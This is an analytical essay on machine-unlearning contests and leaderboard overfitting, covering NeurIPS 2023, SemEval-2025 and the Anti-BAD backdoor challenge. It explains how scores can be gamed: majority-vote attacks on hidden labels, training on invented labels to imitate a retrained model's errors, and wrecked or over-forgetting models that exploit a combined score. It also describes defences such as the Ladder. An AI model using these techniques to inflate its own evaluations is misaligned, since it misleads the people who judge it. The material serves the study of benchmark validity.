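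Kookmin, a method from a team at Kookmin University, is more selective about what it erases. For each weight, it compares how training on the retain set and training on the forget set would push the weight. Where the two pushes agree, further training on the retain set will probably preserve what the weight learned from the forget set. The method therefore resets the 30% of convolution weights for which the pushes differ least. It then trains the network on the retain set for five epochs, with the remaining convolution weights changing at a tenth of the speed of the reset ones.

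The Sebastian method, by Sebastian Oleszko, is the bluntest. It ranks the weights by size, keeps the largest 1% and resets the rest. It then trains the network on the retain set for 3.2 epochs, about a tenth of the original training. During this training, it penalises the network if its predictions on the retained photographs are more or less confident than the original model's.

Five of the eight entries (Seif, Sebastian, Amnesiacs, Sun and Forget) never use the forget set. They weaken everything the model knows and then retrain it on the photographs it may keep, so they would do much the same whoever had asked to be forgotten. This makes gaming less of a concern, because a program that never processes the forgotten faces cannot train the model to give special answers for them. But these methods also risk damaging the whole model every time one person asks for deletion.

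### Did the Sebastian method game the score?

When Triantafillou and colleagues re-examined the leading entries, the Sebastian method had the best forgetting quality but lost the most when they adjusted for utility. The method resets 99% of a network's weights, which sounds more like destroying a model than editing it, so it is natural to suspect that it exploited the score.

The method probably removed a great deal of what the network had learned, and lost some utility as a result. About a hundred thousand of the original weights survive, and everything the network learns afterwards comes from the retain set. This is much closer to retraining from scratch, which the score was meant to reward, than to disguising the answers. The utility ratios also worked as intended, penalising the lost utility so that the method finished fourth. It also did well on a second dataset with its settings unchanged,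 which would be surprising if it had only exploited a quirk of the contest.

None of this shows that the removal was complete. The surviving weights are the largest, so they probably carry more of what the model learned than a random 1% would, and Oleszko reports that a network can keep most of its performance after heavy pruning. Training a new network for the same 3.2 epochs would be a useful check. If the pruned network ended up much more accurate, the surviving weights must have retained useful information, some of which could have come from the forget set. Ribero found that pruned models were not closer to retrained models than to the original, but used simplified versions of the methods and did not mean to rank them.

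Oleszko also tuned the method using the public scores, and thought this tuning was very important for placing high. The Seif method has a setting that looks even more specific to the contest. During repair, it gives photographs from the most common age group twenty times the weight of the others, and most of the forget set came from that group. The contest doesn't show how well this would work if the people asking for deletion were mostly older or younger.

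The fifth-placed entry is a better candidate for gaming than either. In 246 of its 512 runs, the program transposed the network's convolution filters, swapping their rows and columns, and retrained it. In the other 266, it trained the network with invented labels, chosen to reproduce the errors that a model trained from scratch would make on the forget set. This directly produces the outputs that the organisers measured, and the model can learn to make those errors without losing anything it learned from the photographs.

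On the public leaderboard, the transposing method alone scored 0.0720 and the invented labels alone scored 0.0707, so the organisers' formula barely distinguished between a method that scrambles the network and one that imitates the results of forgetting. The second method may also have removed something, since further training tends to do so, but the score cannot show how much.

### The organisers' claim of progress

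Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with five established methods. Several entries beat the established methods, both on forgetting quality alone and on the final score, and the organisers concluded that the contest showed "substantial progress". They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it. Even so, a contest that runs everybody's code has an advantage over the ordinary literature. *MUBox* (2025) reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in deep networks and found that 30.6% came without code to reproduce the experiments.

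The organisers caution that entrants developed their methods by repeatedly trying to improve this score, while researchers may have designed the older methods for other uses and measures of success. To make the comparison fairer, the organisers tuned the older methods on the contest's own score. For most of them, they tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations, and kept the best.

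That is generous, and it deals with the objection that the older methods had poor settings, but it doesn't correct for selection. More than a thousand teams took part, and the organisers compared only the leaders with the older methods. The best of so many attempts at one target would probably beat five methods aimed at other targets, even if nobody had learned much about forgetting in general. Entrants did find ways to make a model's outputs on the forget set look more like those of retrained models, which is a narrower achievement than progress in unlearning.

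Results on measures that entrants were not trying to improve would be better evidence. When the organisers ran a simple membership inference attack, the leading entries again appeared to beat the baseline, but their order changed and the margins of error were too wide for any strong claim. The organisers also measured the gap between each method's accuracy on the forget set and that of retrained models, which is probably the most common measure in the literature. Methods with similar gaps often had very different forgetting quality. In a talk about the results, *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) left open whether algorithms developed for one metric should be expected to work well on another.

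Seif Eddine Achour, who won third prize, doubted the metric itself, arguing that a retrained model is not always the ideal and that similarity to one is a poor guide to how well a method unlearns. As evidence, Achour cited another method that cut accuracy by 24% on a forget set but only 1% on the retain set. Judged against a retrained model, a drop that large could easily count as a failure, because retrained models still recognise most of the faces they have never seen. Achour and the organisers were using different standards of removal, so a higher place on the leaderboard could not have settled which of them was right.

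## Hidden test data and repeated submissions

Entrants who see their score after each submission can use it to decide what to try next, as Sebastian Oleszko did in the NeurIPS contest. This is true whatever standard of removal the score uses. Such tuning can raise a score in two ways without improving removal, and testing on fresh data exposes only one of them.

Suppose the company with the age-guessing model runs its own contest and measures forgetting on forty photographs. An entrant tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the highest score. That setting may really be better, but part of its lead is probably luck in suiting those forty photographs, and that part will disappear on forty new ones. This is adaptive overfitting, which *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) defines as overfitting caused by reusing a test set.

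Another entrant notices that the company's score counts a refusal to guess an age as forgetting, and trains the model to refuse. Because this entrant has tuned the method to the scoring rule, it will score just as high on forty new photographs.

### How to score 69% without learning anything

Suppose a contest's organisers hide 1,000 yes/no labels and tell entrants what share of them each submission gets right. An entrant who knows nothing about the task sends in 400 lists of random answers. Each list gets about 500 labels right, but on average the count is about 13 above or below 500.

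The entrant now swaps yes and no in every list that scored below half, so a list with 487 correct answers becomes one with 513. All 400 lists are now at least half right, and they average about 513 correct answers.

Finally, the entrant takes a majority vote of the 400 lists on each label. An average of 205 lists are right about each label, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about ten. The number is above 200 for about 69% of the labels, so the expected score is about 69%. On 1,000 fresh labels, the same entrant would score about 50%.

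With k submissions and n hidden labels, the expected score is roughly Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its centre. With 1,000 labels, a hundred submissions would give about 60%, and a thousand about 79%. Most of the gain comes from combining the feedback, since the best single list out of 400 would score only about 55%. With 10,000 labels, 400 submissions would give only 56%.

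Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack of this kind that discards the lists scoring below half instead of inverting them, which would give about 64% in the example above. They tried it on a simulated leaderboard with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the same answers stayed at chance level on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the scores stops the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

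Few entrants would attack a leaderboard so openly, but an honest analyst can get a similar result by following an ordinary routine. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data in which 10,000 attributes were random noise and each label was set by a coin flip. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each correlation on the hidden data, and combined the 500 strongest attributes that passed into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on the same hidden data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

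### Revealing less with each score

The problem comes from what entrants learn about the hidden data, so organisers can reduce it by telling them less. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the number of hidden examples needed to keep every reported score within τ of its true value. If entrants fix all m submissions in advance, this number grows only as log m / τ². If entrants can base each submission on earlier scores, and the organisers report exact averages, it can grow in proportion to m.

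Adding random noise to every score reduces the number of hidden examples needed to roughly √m · (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2). If we ignore the logarithm, a hundred times as many submissions then require ten times as much hidden data instead of a hundred times as much. The noise hides the effect of any single hidden example on the score, as in differential privacy.

The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues describes a program called Thresholdout, which answers most questions while revealing little about the hidden data. For each question, it compares the average on the training data, which the analyst already has, with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports the training average. If they are far apart, it reports the hidden average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

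For m questions and a chance β that any answer is off by τ or more, the amount of hidden data that suffices is, up to a constant,

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so asking more of them requires little extra hidden data. The data requirement grows much faster with B, the number of times the analyst may overfit. In the experiment with random noise, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, although the settings were looser than the proof requires.

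Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder specifically for contests. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.01, and set the entrant's best error rate to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden data.
3. If this beats the entrant's best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and store it as the new best.
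4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so an entrant can improve by 0.01 only about a hundred times and receives at most about a hundred new scores, however many submissions they make. In the example with 400 random lists, only six or seven would beat every list before them, even if no minimum improvement were required. The entrant would learn almost nothing about the rest, and a majority vote of those six or seven would score about 55%.

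With k submissions and n hidden examples, the Ladder's largest error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can be of the order of √(k/n), which grows tenfold when the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee is loose for a small contest, because with 1,000 hidden examples and 400 submissions the formula gives about 0.23 before it is multiplied by an unknown constant. Blum and Hardt's simulation is better evidence that the Ladder helps in practice, because its scores under attack stayed within the range expected from chance.

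They also offer a version with no step size to choose. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each hidden example, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n.

The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore a Kaggle photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, only a few places in the top ten changed. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a 2016 paper that tests the Ladder on numerical predictions, points out that publishing every score lets careless entrants overfit by accident. The Ladder's main weakness is that an entrant with several accounts can collect several sets of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number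 of accounts.

### Overfitting in real contests

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues thought that the problem the theory describes occurred frequently in Kaggle's contests. They pointed to gaps between scores on the reused public test data and scores on the private data.

A much more thorough study by Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. It compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle normally divides the test data at random, so entrants who had overfitted to the public part should have done worse on the private part. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,247 submissions, the two scores were usually very close. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the largest differences were about one percentage point.

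Five of the 34 accuracy contests had noticeably larger gaps. One had a data split that wasn't properly random, and three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but all were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say that a firm recommendation needs broader study. They found more irregularities among the top submissions than chance would produce, so they claim only that the effects of overfitting were small, not that it never happens.

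Researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one.

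A drop that large could come from overfitting, random sampling or slightly harder images. Sampling error, at about one percentage point, was too small to explain it. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers. The newer ones lost less accuracy, although overfitting should have made them lose more, because they came after more years of tuning to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

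Harder images were therefore the more likely cause. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found that much of the ImageNet drop came from a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones for quality. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The theory correctly describes the worst an entrant could do, but most entrants do nothing like it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives two reasons why entrants usually learn less about the hidden test data than the worst case allows. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them reveals much less than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Researchers also tend to publish only when they have clearly beaten the previous best. Blum and Hardt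 similarly note that an entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check for a clear improvement is in effect running the Ladder voluntarily.

More recent work on automated tuning is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of the runs it analysed, but at least some harm in the other 40% or so.

How far this evidence applies to unlearning is uncertain, because the hidden test sets are small. Both forget sets had far fewer than 10,000 items. The NeurIPS set had nearly 500 photographs, and SemEval's had 697 documents, including the public ones. Some of the NeurIPS photographs showed the same person, so there were even fewer independent cases, as in the contest with seven people's brain recordings.

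But entrants also had fewer opportunities to overfit. Triantafillou and colleagues count 1,923 submissions in the NeurIPS contest, about a twentieth of the number in the largest Kaggle contest above. Entrants also submitted programs and never saw the photographs, so they could not construct answers label by label as in the attack, though they could still choose settings that happened to suit those photographs. Adaptive overfitting was probably a minor problem at NeurIPS, and the fresh split for the final ranking should have removed most of it.

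### Publishing only the best attempt

An entrant can also benefit from luck, without learning anything from earlier scores, by making many attempts and reporting the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed language models. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

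If 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about two standard errors above their true score through luck alone. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. This is a reason to read their recommendations carefully, but the inflation from choosing the highest of many noisy scores follows from simple statistics.

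LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed how much this matters, writing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. That answers the concern about lucky scores, provided the new votes are for the same model. Singh and colleagues had found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use. Under the policy it updated in April 2026, Arena requires companies to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and removes a model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.

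Collecting new votes does not correct for the advantage a version gains when its developer adapts it to the leaderboard's voters and their questions. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set of similar questions. The gain would probably be much the same on new questions from the same visitors. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

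In an unlearning contest, a low ε on a forget set is useful only as evidence that the influence of the photographs has gone, and tuning to the measure weakens that evidence. Such tuning is easier to defend in a contest decided by votes, if the aim is to please the people who vote.

### Why a forget set is hard to hide

Organisers of an unlearning contest have to keep the test questions secret as well as the answers, or entrants could retrain the model on the retain set alone, as the SemEval organisers feared. In an ordinary prediction contest, organisers can release the questions and withhold only the answers.

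Retraining the model without the forget set is perfect removal by the reference standard, so no test of the finished model could fairly penalise an entrant for doing it. The entrant would only have broken the limit on computing time, which organisers cannot check if they receive only the finished weights. An entrant with the forget set and the training data could also train a few hundred reference models on their own hardware and build a program that imitates those models' outputs on the forget set.

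| Contest | What entrants had | What the organisers hid | New material for the final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2023 | The task and most of the scoring method | Photographs, original and retrained models, attacks, output function | A fresh division into forget and retain sets |
| SemEval-2025 | Both models, public forget and retain documents | Private forget and retain documents | The private documents |
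| Anti-BAD | Backdoored models, unlabelled test inputs | Correct answers to the test inputs | New backdoored models and inputs |

The NeurIPS organisers hid the most information. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that they concealed the attacks and the output function to keep entrants from tailoring methods to them. For the final ranking, they used a new random seed to choose which people the models should forget, and they drew another split when they re-examined the leading entries for their report.

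The new split would expose a program that only suited the people in the public forget set. But the face collection, the network and the scoring method stayed the same, so it would not expose a program tuned to those. Entrants can raise their scores without knowing the formula, because the public leaderboard shows which changes help. Hiding the formula discourages the most direct tricks, such as writing a program around a known cut-off, but it only slows tuning to the measure.

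Ramakrishna and colleagues report that each SemEval team could submit up to five files, and the best one counted if it finished in time and kept the model useful. Five attempts give a team little chance to learn from feedback, but counting the best one still lets luck raise the score somewhat. If all five files were equally good, the best would score about 1.2 standard errors too high on average.

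That casts little doubt on first place on the larger model, where the winner scored 0.706 and the runner-up 0.487. The third-placed team scored 0.470, and luck could more easily explain the gap of 0.017 between second and third. A team that submitted five files would also have had a small advantage over one that submitted a single file.

The private documents may not have been completely secret either. The organisers had trained the two models to memorise the documents and then released the models. If they used the same models for the final evaluation, entrants already had the private text in the weights and could have tried to extract it with prompts. Extracting it would not have told them which documents to forget, so it probably would not have helped much.

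Genμ gave entrants the most freedom. Because they scored their own models, nothing limited how often they could try before uploading a score.

Anti-BAD had no forget set to protect, so its organisers could release new models and inputs for the test phase and withhold only the correct answers. Roelofs and colleagues warn that when Kaggle uses this arrangement, entrants may still find ways to fit their methods to the unlabelled test examples. In a backdoor contest, entrants can also search the inputs for anything that looks like a trigger.

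### Comparing Anti-BAD's two phases

The Anti-BAD Challenge allows a direct check for overfitting, because the organisers published scores for both the development and test phases. During the 86-day development phase, each team could make three submissions per day in each of the three tracks, or up to 258 per track. In the example with 1,000 yes/no labels, 258 random submissions would be enough to score about 66%. The test phase had a limit of five submissions per track, which would give about 52%.

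In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), the three leading teams all scored lower in the test phase than in development. The test phase seems to have been harder, like the new ImageNet images, so the lower scores are not necessarily a sign of overfitting. The clean reference, a model that the organisers trained for each task without any backdoor, also dropped from 90.51 to 87.45, although it was not a competition entry. Measuring each team's distance from the clean reference allows for the difference in difficulty.

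| Entry | Development score | Distance from clean reference | Test score | Distance from clean reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIST_ICT (first) | 93.10 | +2.59 | 90.98 | +3.53 |
| UNIST (second) | 91.54 | +1.03 | 87.07 | −0.38 |
| ptrcklv (third) | 89.97 | −0.54 | 86.76 | −0.69 |
| Organisers' baseline | 87.38 | −3.13 | 81.15 | −6.30 |

AIST_ICT moved further ahead of the clean reference, whereas its lead should have shrunk if it came from overfitting to the development inputs. UNIST lost 1.41 points relative to the reference and dropped below it. This might suggest some overfitting, but the new models alone can evidently cause changes of this size. The baseline lost 3.17 points, even though it only averages the weights of the supplied models and the organisers had no reason to tune it to the leaderboard.

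Scores for individual tasks vary even more. On the first classification task, the baseline was 0.53 points below the clean reference in development and 12.42 below it in the test phase. Two other teams, trkosire and ibaharul, scored about 41 on the first multilingual task in development and about 94 on its replacement, which helped trkosire rise from eighth to fifth and ibaharul from ninth to fourth. The overall score averages only six tasks, so one unusual result can move a team several places even if each task has many test inputs.

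The same three teams still finished first, second and third in both phases. If the final order of the nine entries had been random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 504. Something about these teams' work clearly carried over to models they had not seen. The rules allowed any approach in development but limited computing time in the test phase, and teams could change methods between phases. Their success may therefore have come from their skill more than from any particular method. NeurIPS avoided this ambiguity by scoring the same code again on the new split.

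The order of second and third place is less certain. UNIST led ptrcklv by 1.57 points in development but by only 0.31 in the test phase. Close scores like these often don't reflect a real difference. Blum and Hardt analysed a photo-rating contest, using the private data to compare the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish only two of the other nine from the leader.

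Unchanged ranks also cannot show that the leading teams removed the backdoors, because a team that had found a good way to correct the answers without removing the backdoors could have kept its place just as easily.

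## How a combined score can reward the wrong thing

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It differs from cheating because it need not break any rule. An entrant who steals the private forget set has cheated, even if the model does forget. In honest optimisation, the score rises because the model has got better at the task. Gains from metric gaming persist on new test material, unlike gains from adaptive overfitting.

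An entrant who keeps whichever settings score highest can exploit flaws in the scoring formula without meaning to. Intent matters if the organisers are deciding whether to blame the entrant, but the score is equally poor evidence of removal either way.

The risk is greater when organisers add several measures together, because a large gain on one can offset complete failure on another. This is clear in SemEval-2025 Task 4, because its organisers published each part of the score and some teams published results for models that had plainly failed at the task.

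### How SemEval calculated its score

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran two tests on each of the contest's three kinds of document (invented stories, invented biographies and Wikipedia biographies). In the regurgitation test, the model had to continue a document that was cut off partway through its second half. They compared its continuation with the original using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In the knowledge test, the model answered a question about the document, such as when somebody was born. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, ignoring capitalisation.

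Three kinds of document, two tests and two sets (forget and retain) make 12 measures. For the forget set, the organisers subtracted each result from 1, so that a high number always meant success. They then took the harmonic mean:

task score = 12 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₂).

A harmonic mean stays close to the worst results, and if any of the 12 measures is zero, the task score is zero. The team Mr. Snuffleupagus had an ordinary average of 0.557 across the 12 measures, but its task score was only 0.387. Its model did badly at continuing the retained Wikipedia biographies (0.145) and at answering questions about the retained invented people (0.167).

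The second part of the score came from a membership inference attack. The organisers took some of the Wikipedia biographies in the forget set and some similar biographies that the model had not seen. Suppose somebody picks one of each at random. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model rates the one from the forget set as the more probable text. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack does no better than a coin toss. The organisers converted it as follows:

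membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

This gives 1 when the AUC is 0.5, and 0 when the AUC is either 0 or 1.

The third part was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The final score was the plain average of the three parts.

The equal weights are misleading because the component scores don't have equal room to change. Guessing gets about 0.25 on MMLU, where each question has four options, and the unedited model got only 0.494. An entrant who destroyed all the model's general knowledge would therefore lose about 0.08 from the final score, while moving the membership score from 0 to 1 would add 0.33.

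### First place depended on the membership test

These are the results for the five leading teams on the larger model. The last column averages only the task score and MMLU.

| Team | Tasks | Membership | MMLU | Final score | Without membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.708 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.635 |
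| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.436 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.489 |

ZJUKLAB beat the winner, AILS-NTUA, on both the tasks and MMLU. Without the membership test, ZJUKLAB would have come first with about 0.71, and AILS-NTUA and YNU would have tied for second with about 0.64.

This does not make the result arbitrary, because AILS-NTUA would still have won if the organisers had given the membership test any weight above about 8% and divided the rest equally. Organisers of a privacy contest also have good reason to look for traces of the documents a model was meant to forget.

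But this one attack covered only the Wikipedia biographies, so it didn't test for traces of the stories or the invented people's telephone numbers. It may also have been fairly noisy. *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Srivasthav P and Garlapati, 2025) reports that the organisers gave entrants a practice version with 150 documents on each side. If the official test was the same size, chance alone would typically lower a perfect model's membership score by about 0.05.

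### Two readings of ZJUKLAB's 0.048

A membership score of 0.048 can come from an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. At 0.976, the model nearly always assigns a higher probability to the forget-set biographies than to unseen ones, so forgetting has failed. At 0.024, it nearly always assigns them a lower probability than unseen ones, so forgetting has gone too far.

Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score as a sign that ZJUKLAB had not completely removed the information, but the team's own paper suggests the opposite. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training two models by the same method with different settings, then merging them.

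| Model | Data | Tasks | AUC | Membership | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgets too much | Public | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 |
| Forgets too little | Public | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 |
| The two merged | Public | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 |
| Official entry | Private | 0.944 | Not given | 0.048 | 0.471 |

The merged model scored 0.806 overall on the public documents, which would have won the contest easily, but its membership score fell sharply on the private ones.

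Excessive forgetting is the more likely explanation. The official membership score almost matches that of the model that forgot too much, and the task scores are also close. The organisers' breakdown of the 12 measures seems to have the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU swapped, since the harmonic mean of each row gives the other team's task score, but all six forget-set results are above 0.90 in both rows. A model that still assigned a high probability to those biographies would probably have reproduced more of them.

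Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the public and private data caused the collapse. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, give a more specific reason for a similar problem with their own entry. They say the final dataset was about twice the size of the public one, and think the larger model was trained for more steps than it needed. The same settings could have pushed ZJUKLAB's model from balanced forgetting into excessive forgetting.

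The organisers could have shown whether a model forgot too little or too much by publishing the AUC. A team whose model forgets too little should train it for longer, while a team whose model forgets too much should stop earlier. The risks to the people concerned also differ. An outsider could extract the text if the model forgets too little, while forgetting too much risks the Streisand effect.

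A model can have both faults and still get a perfect membership score. Suppose a model still has memorised 75 of the 150 biographies it was meant to forget, and rates the other 75 as less probable than any unseen text. It then rates a biography from the 150 as more probable than an unseen one exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5 and the membership score is 1, although the model has treated all 150 abnormally. The NeurIPS test would have been much harder to fool in this way because it examined each photograph separately. Nobody has shown that a SemEval entry behaved like this, but any model made by merging one that forgets too much with one that forgets too little would be worth checking for it.

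Some entrants also misunderstood the measure. Srivasthav P and Garlapati write that the membership score should be around 0.5, but the ideal score is 1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5.

### How a wrecked model could beat fourth place

Suppose an entrant replaces all the model's weights with random numbers. The model can no longer answer questions about the retained documents, so its task score is 0. It treats forgotten and unseen biographies alike, so its membership score is about 1. It guesses on MMLU and gets about 0.25. Its final score is

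(0 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.42,

which is higher than the 0.376 that earned fourth place. A model that nobody has edited also gets 0 on the tasks, because it still recites the forget set. It gets 0 for membership and 0.494 on MMLU, so its final score is only about 0.16. By this formula, an entrant who destroys the model does much better than one who does nothing.

The membership result is correct in this case, since a random network contains no trace of the forgotten documents. But adding it to the other parts of the score lets perfect forgetting make up for a useless model. The NeurIPS organisers instead multiplied forgetting quality by two utility ratios, so a random network would have scored close to zero.

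Srivasthav P and Garlapati tried random weights and got a score of 0.397. The table below lists their result with the organisers' four baselines and two teams' official scores, from lowest to highest.

| Model | Tasks | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model (local test) | 0 | 0 | 0.512 | 0.170 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |
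| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| Random weights (local test) | 0 | 0.936 | 0.255 | 0.397 |
| Cyber for AI (entry) | 0 | 0.999 | 0.229 | 0.409 |
| NeuroReset (entry) | 0.152 | 0.876 | 0.232 | 0.420 |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, making those documents less and less probable. The method has no limit on this, and the model can end up producing nonsense whatever the prompt. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the original on the retain set, but it evidently did not prevent the collapse here. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation is similar to gradient ascent but collapses more slowly.

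Among these models, the final score rises almost exactly as general knowledge falls. A team choosing among the four baselines by final score alone would have picked one of the two that did the most damage to general knowledge.

Cyber for AI's entry fits the pattern of a wrecked model almost perfectly. Srivasthav P and Garlapati call their scores "promising results in verifiable LLM unlearning", but their entry scored only 0.012 higher than random weights. To their credit, they ran and reported the random-weights experiment themselves, and remarked on how well it scored. NeuroReset's model was not completely wrecked, because a task score of 0.152 means that none of the 12 measures was zero. Still, its MMLU result was no better than guessing, and more than two thirds of its final score came from the membership test.

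### What the utility floor blocked

Ramakrishna and colleagues had anticipated this problem. For the official ranking on the larger model, they accepted only entries that scored above 0.371 on MMLU, which is 75% of the unedited model's 0.494. This rule excluded Cyber for AI and NeuroReset, and would have excluded random weights too. The organisers set no minimum for the smaller model, which already scored close to chance on MMLU. Chen, Luo and Tang (2025) report in *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that, on the smaller model, an entry with a task score of 0 finished one place above theirs, which scored 0.955.

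The floor probably excluded several teams. *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues, 2025) counts only 14 valid participants among the 24 teams, though some of the others may have run out of time or submitted programs that failed.

The most important exclusion was Agrawal and Huang's team, SHA256. It scored 0.964 on the tasks and 0.894 for membership, and its final score of 0.711 was slightly above the winner's 0.706. But its MMLU result was 0.275, so the organisers disqualified it.

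Unlike a random network, SHA256's model still reproduced the retained documents and answered questions about them, because a task score of 0.964 is only possible if none of the 12 measures was below about 0.69. But the model had lost nearly all the general knowledge that MMLU measures.

The method helps explain this. Agrawal and Huang first looked for the layers where the model stores facts about people. They added noise to a person's name in a question until the model answered wrongly, then restored the original signals one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. This pointed to the earliest layers, 0 to 5. They then trained only those layers, making the forget set less probable and applying a larger penalty whenever performance on the retain set got worse. Nothing in the method protected what the model knew beyond the retained documents.

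Without MMLU and the floor, SHA256 would have looked like an excellent entry. Any score that measures utility only on the retain set has this weakness, because a few hundred documents poorly represent everything a language model can do, particularly when the entrant's program trains on those same documents.

The disqualification was therefore right, even though nothing suggests that the team tried to exploit the formula. The team compared four versions of the method on the public data. All four stayed above 0.371 on MMLU, and the best scored 0.467 overall.

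### What the floor still allowed

A model can lose about half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and still meet a floor of 75% of the original score. Guessing gives 0.25, and the unedited model scores only about 0.24 above that. The winning model lost about a fifth of its advantage.

The floor also did not stop an entry that failed the tasks from scoring well. Suppose an entrant removes every trace of the Wikipedia biographies but leaves the model able to answer every question about the invented stories in the forget set. The task score is 0 because at least one of the 12 measures is 0. The membership score is 1 because the attack tests only the Wikipedia biographies, and MMLU can stay at 0.494. The final score is then about 0.50, enough for second place.

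This example is hypothetical, but one of Srivasthav P and Garlapati's local trials came fairly close to it. The trial scored 0 on the tasks, 0.67 for membership and 0.461 on MMLU, comfortably above the floor. Its total of 0.377 was just above the fourth-place score, although the team measured it on public data and the official scores came from private data.

The entries' MMLU results formed two clusters, one on each side of the 0.371 floor, with most entries in the upper one. This pattern led the organisers, Ramakrishna and colleagues, to suspect that teams had deliberately stopped unlearning before their results fell below the floor.

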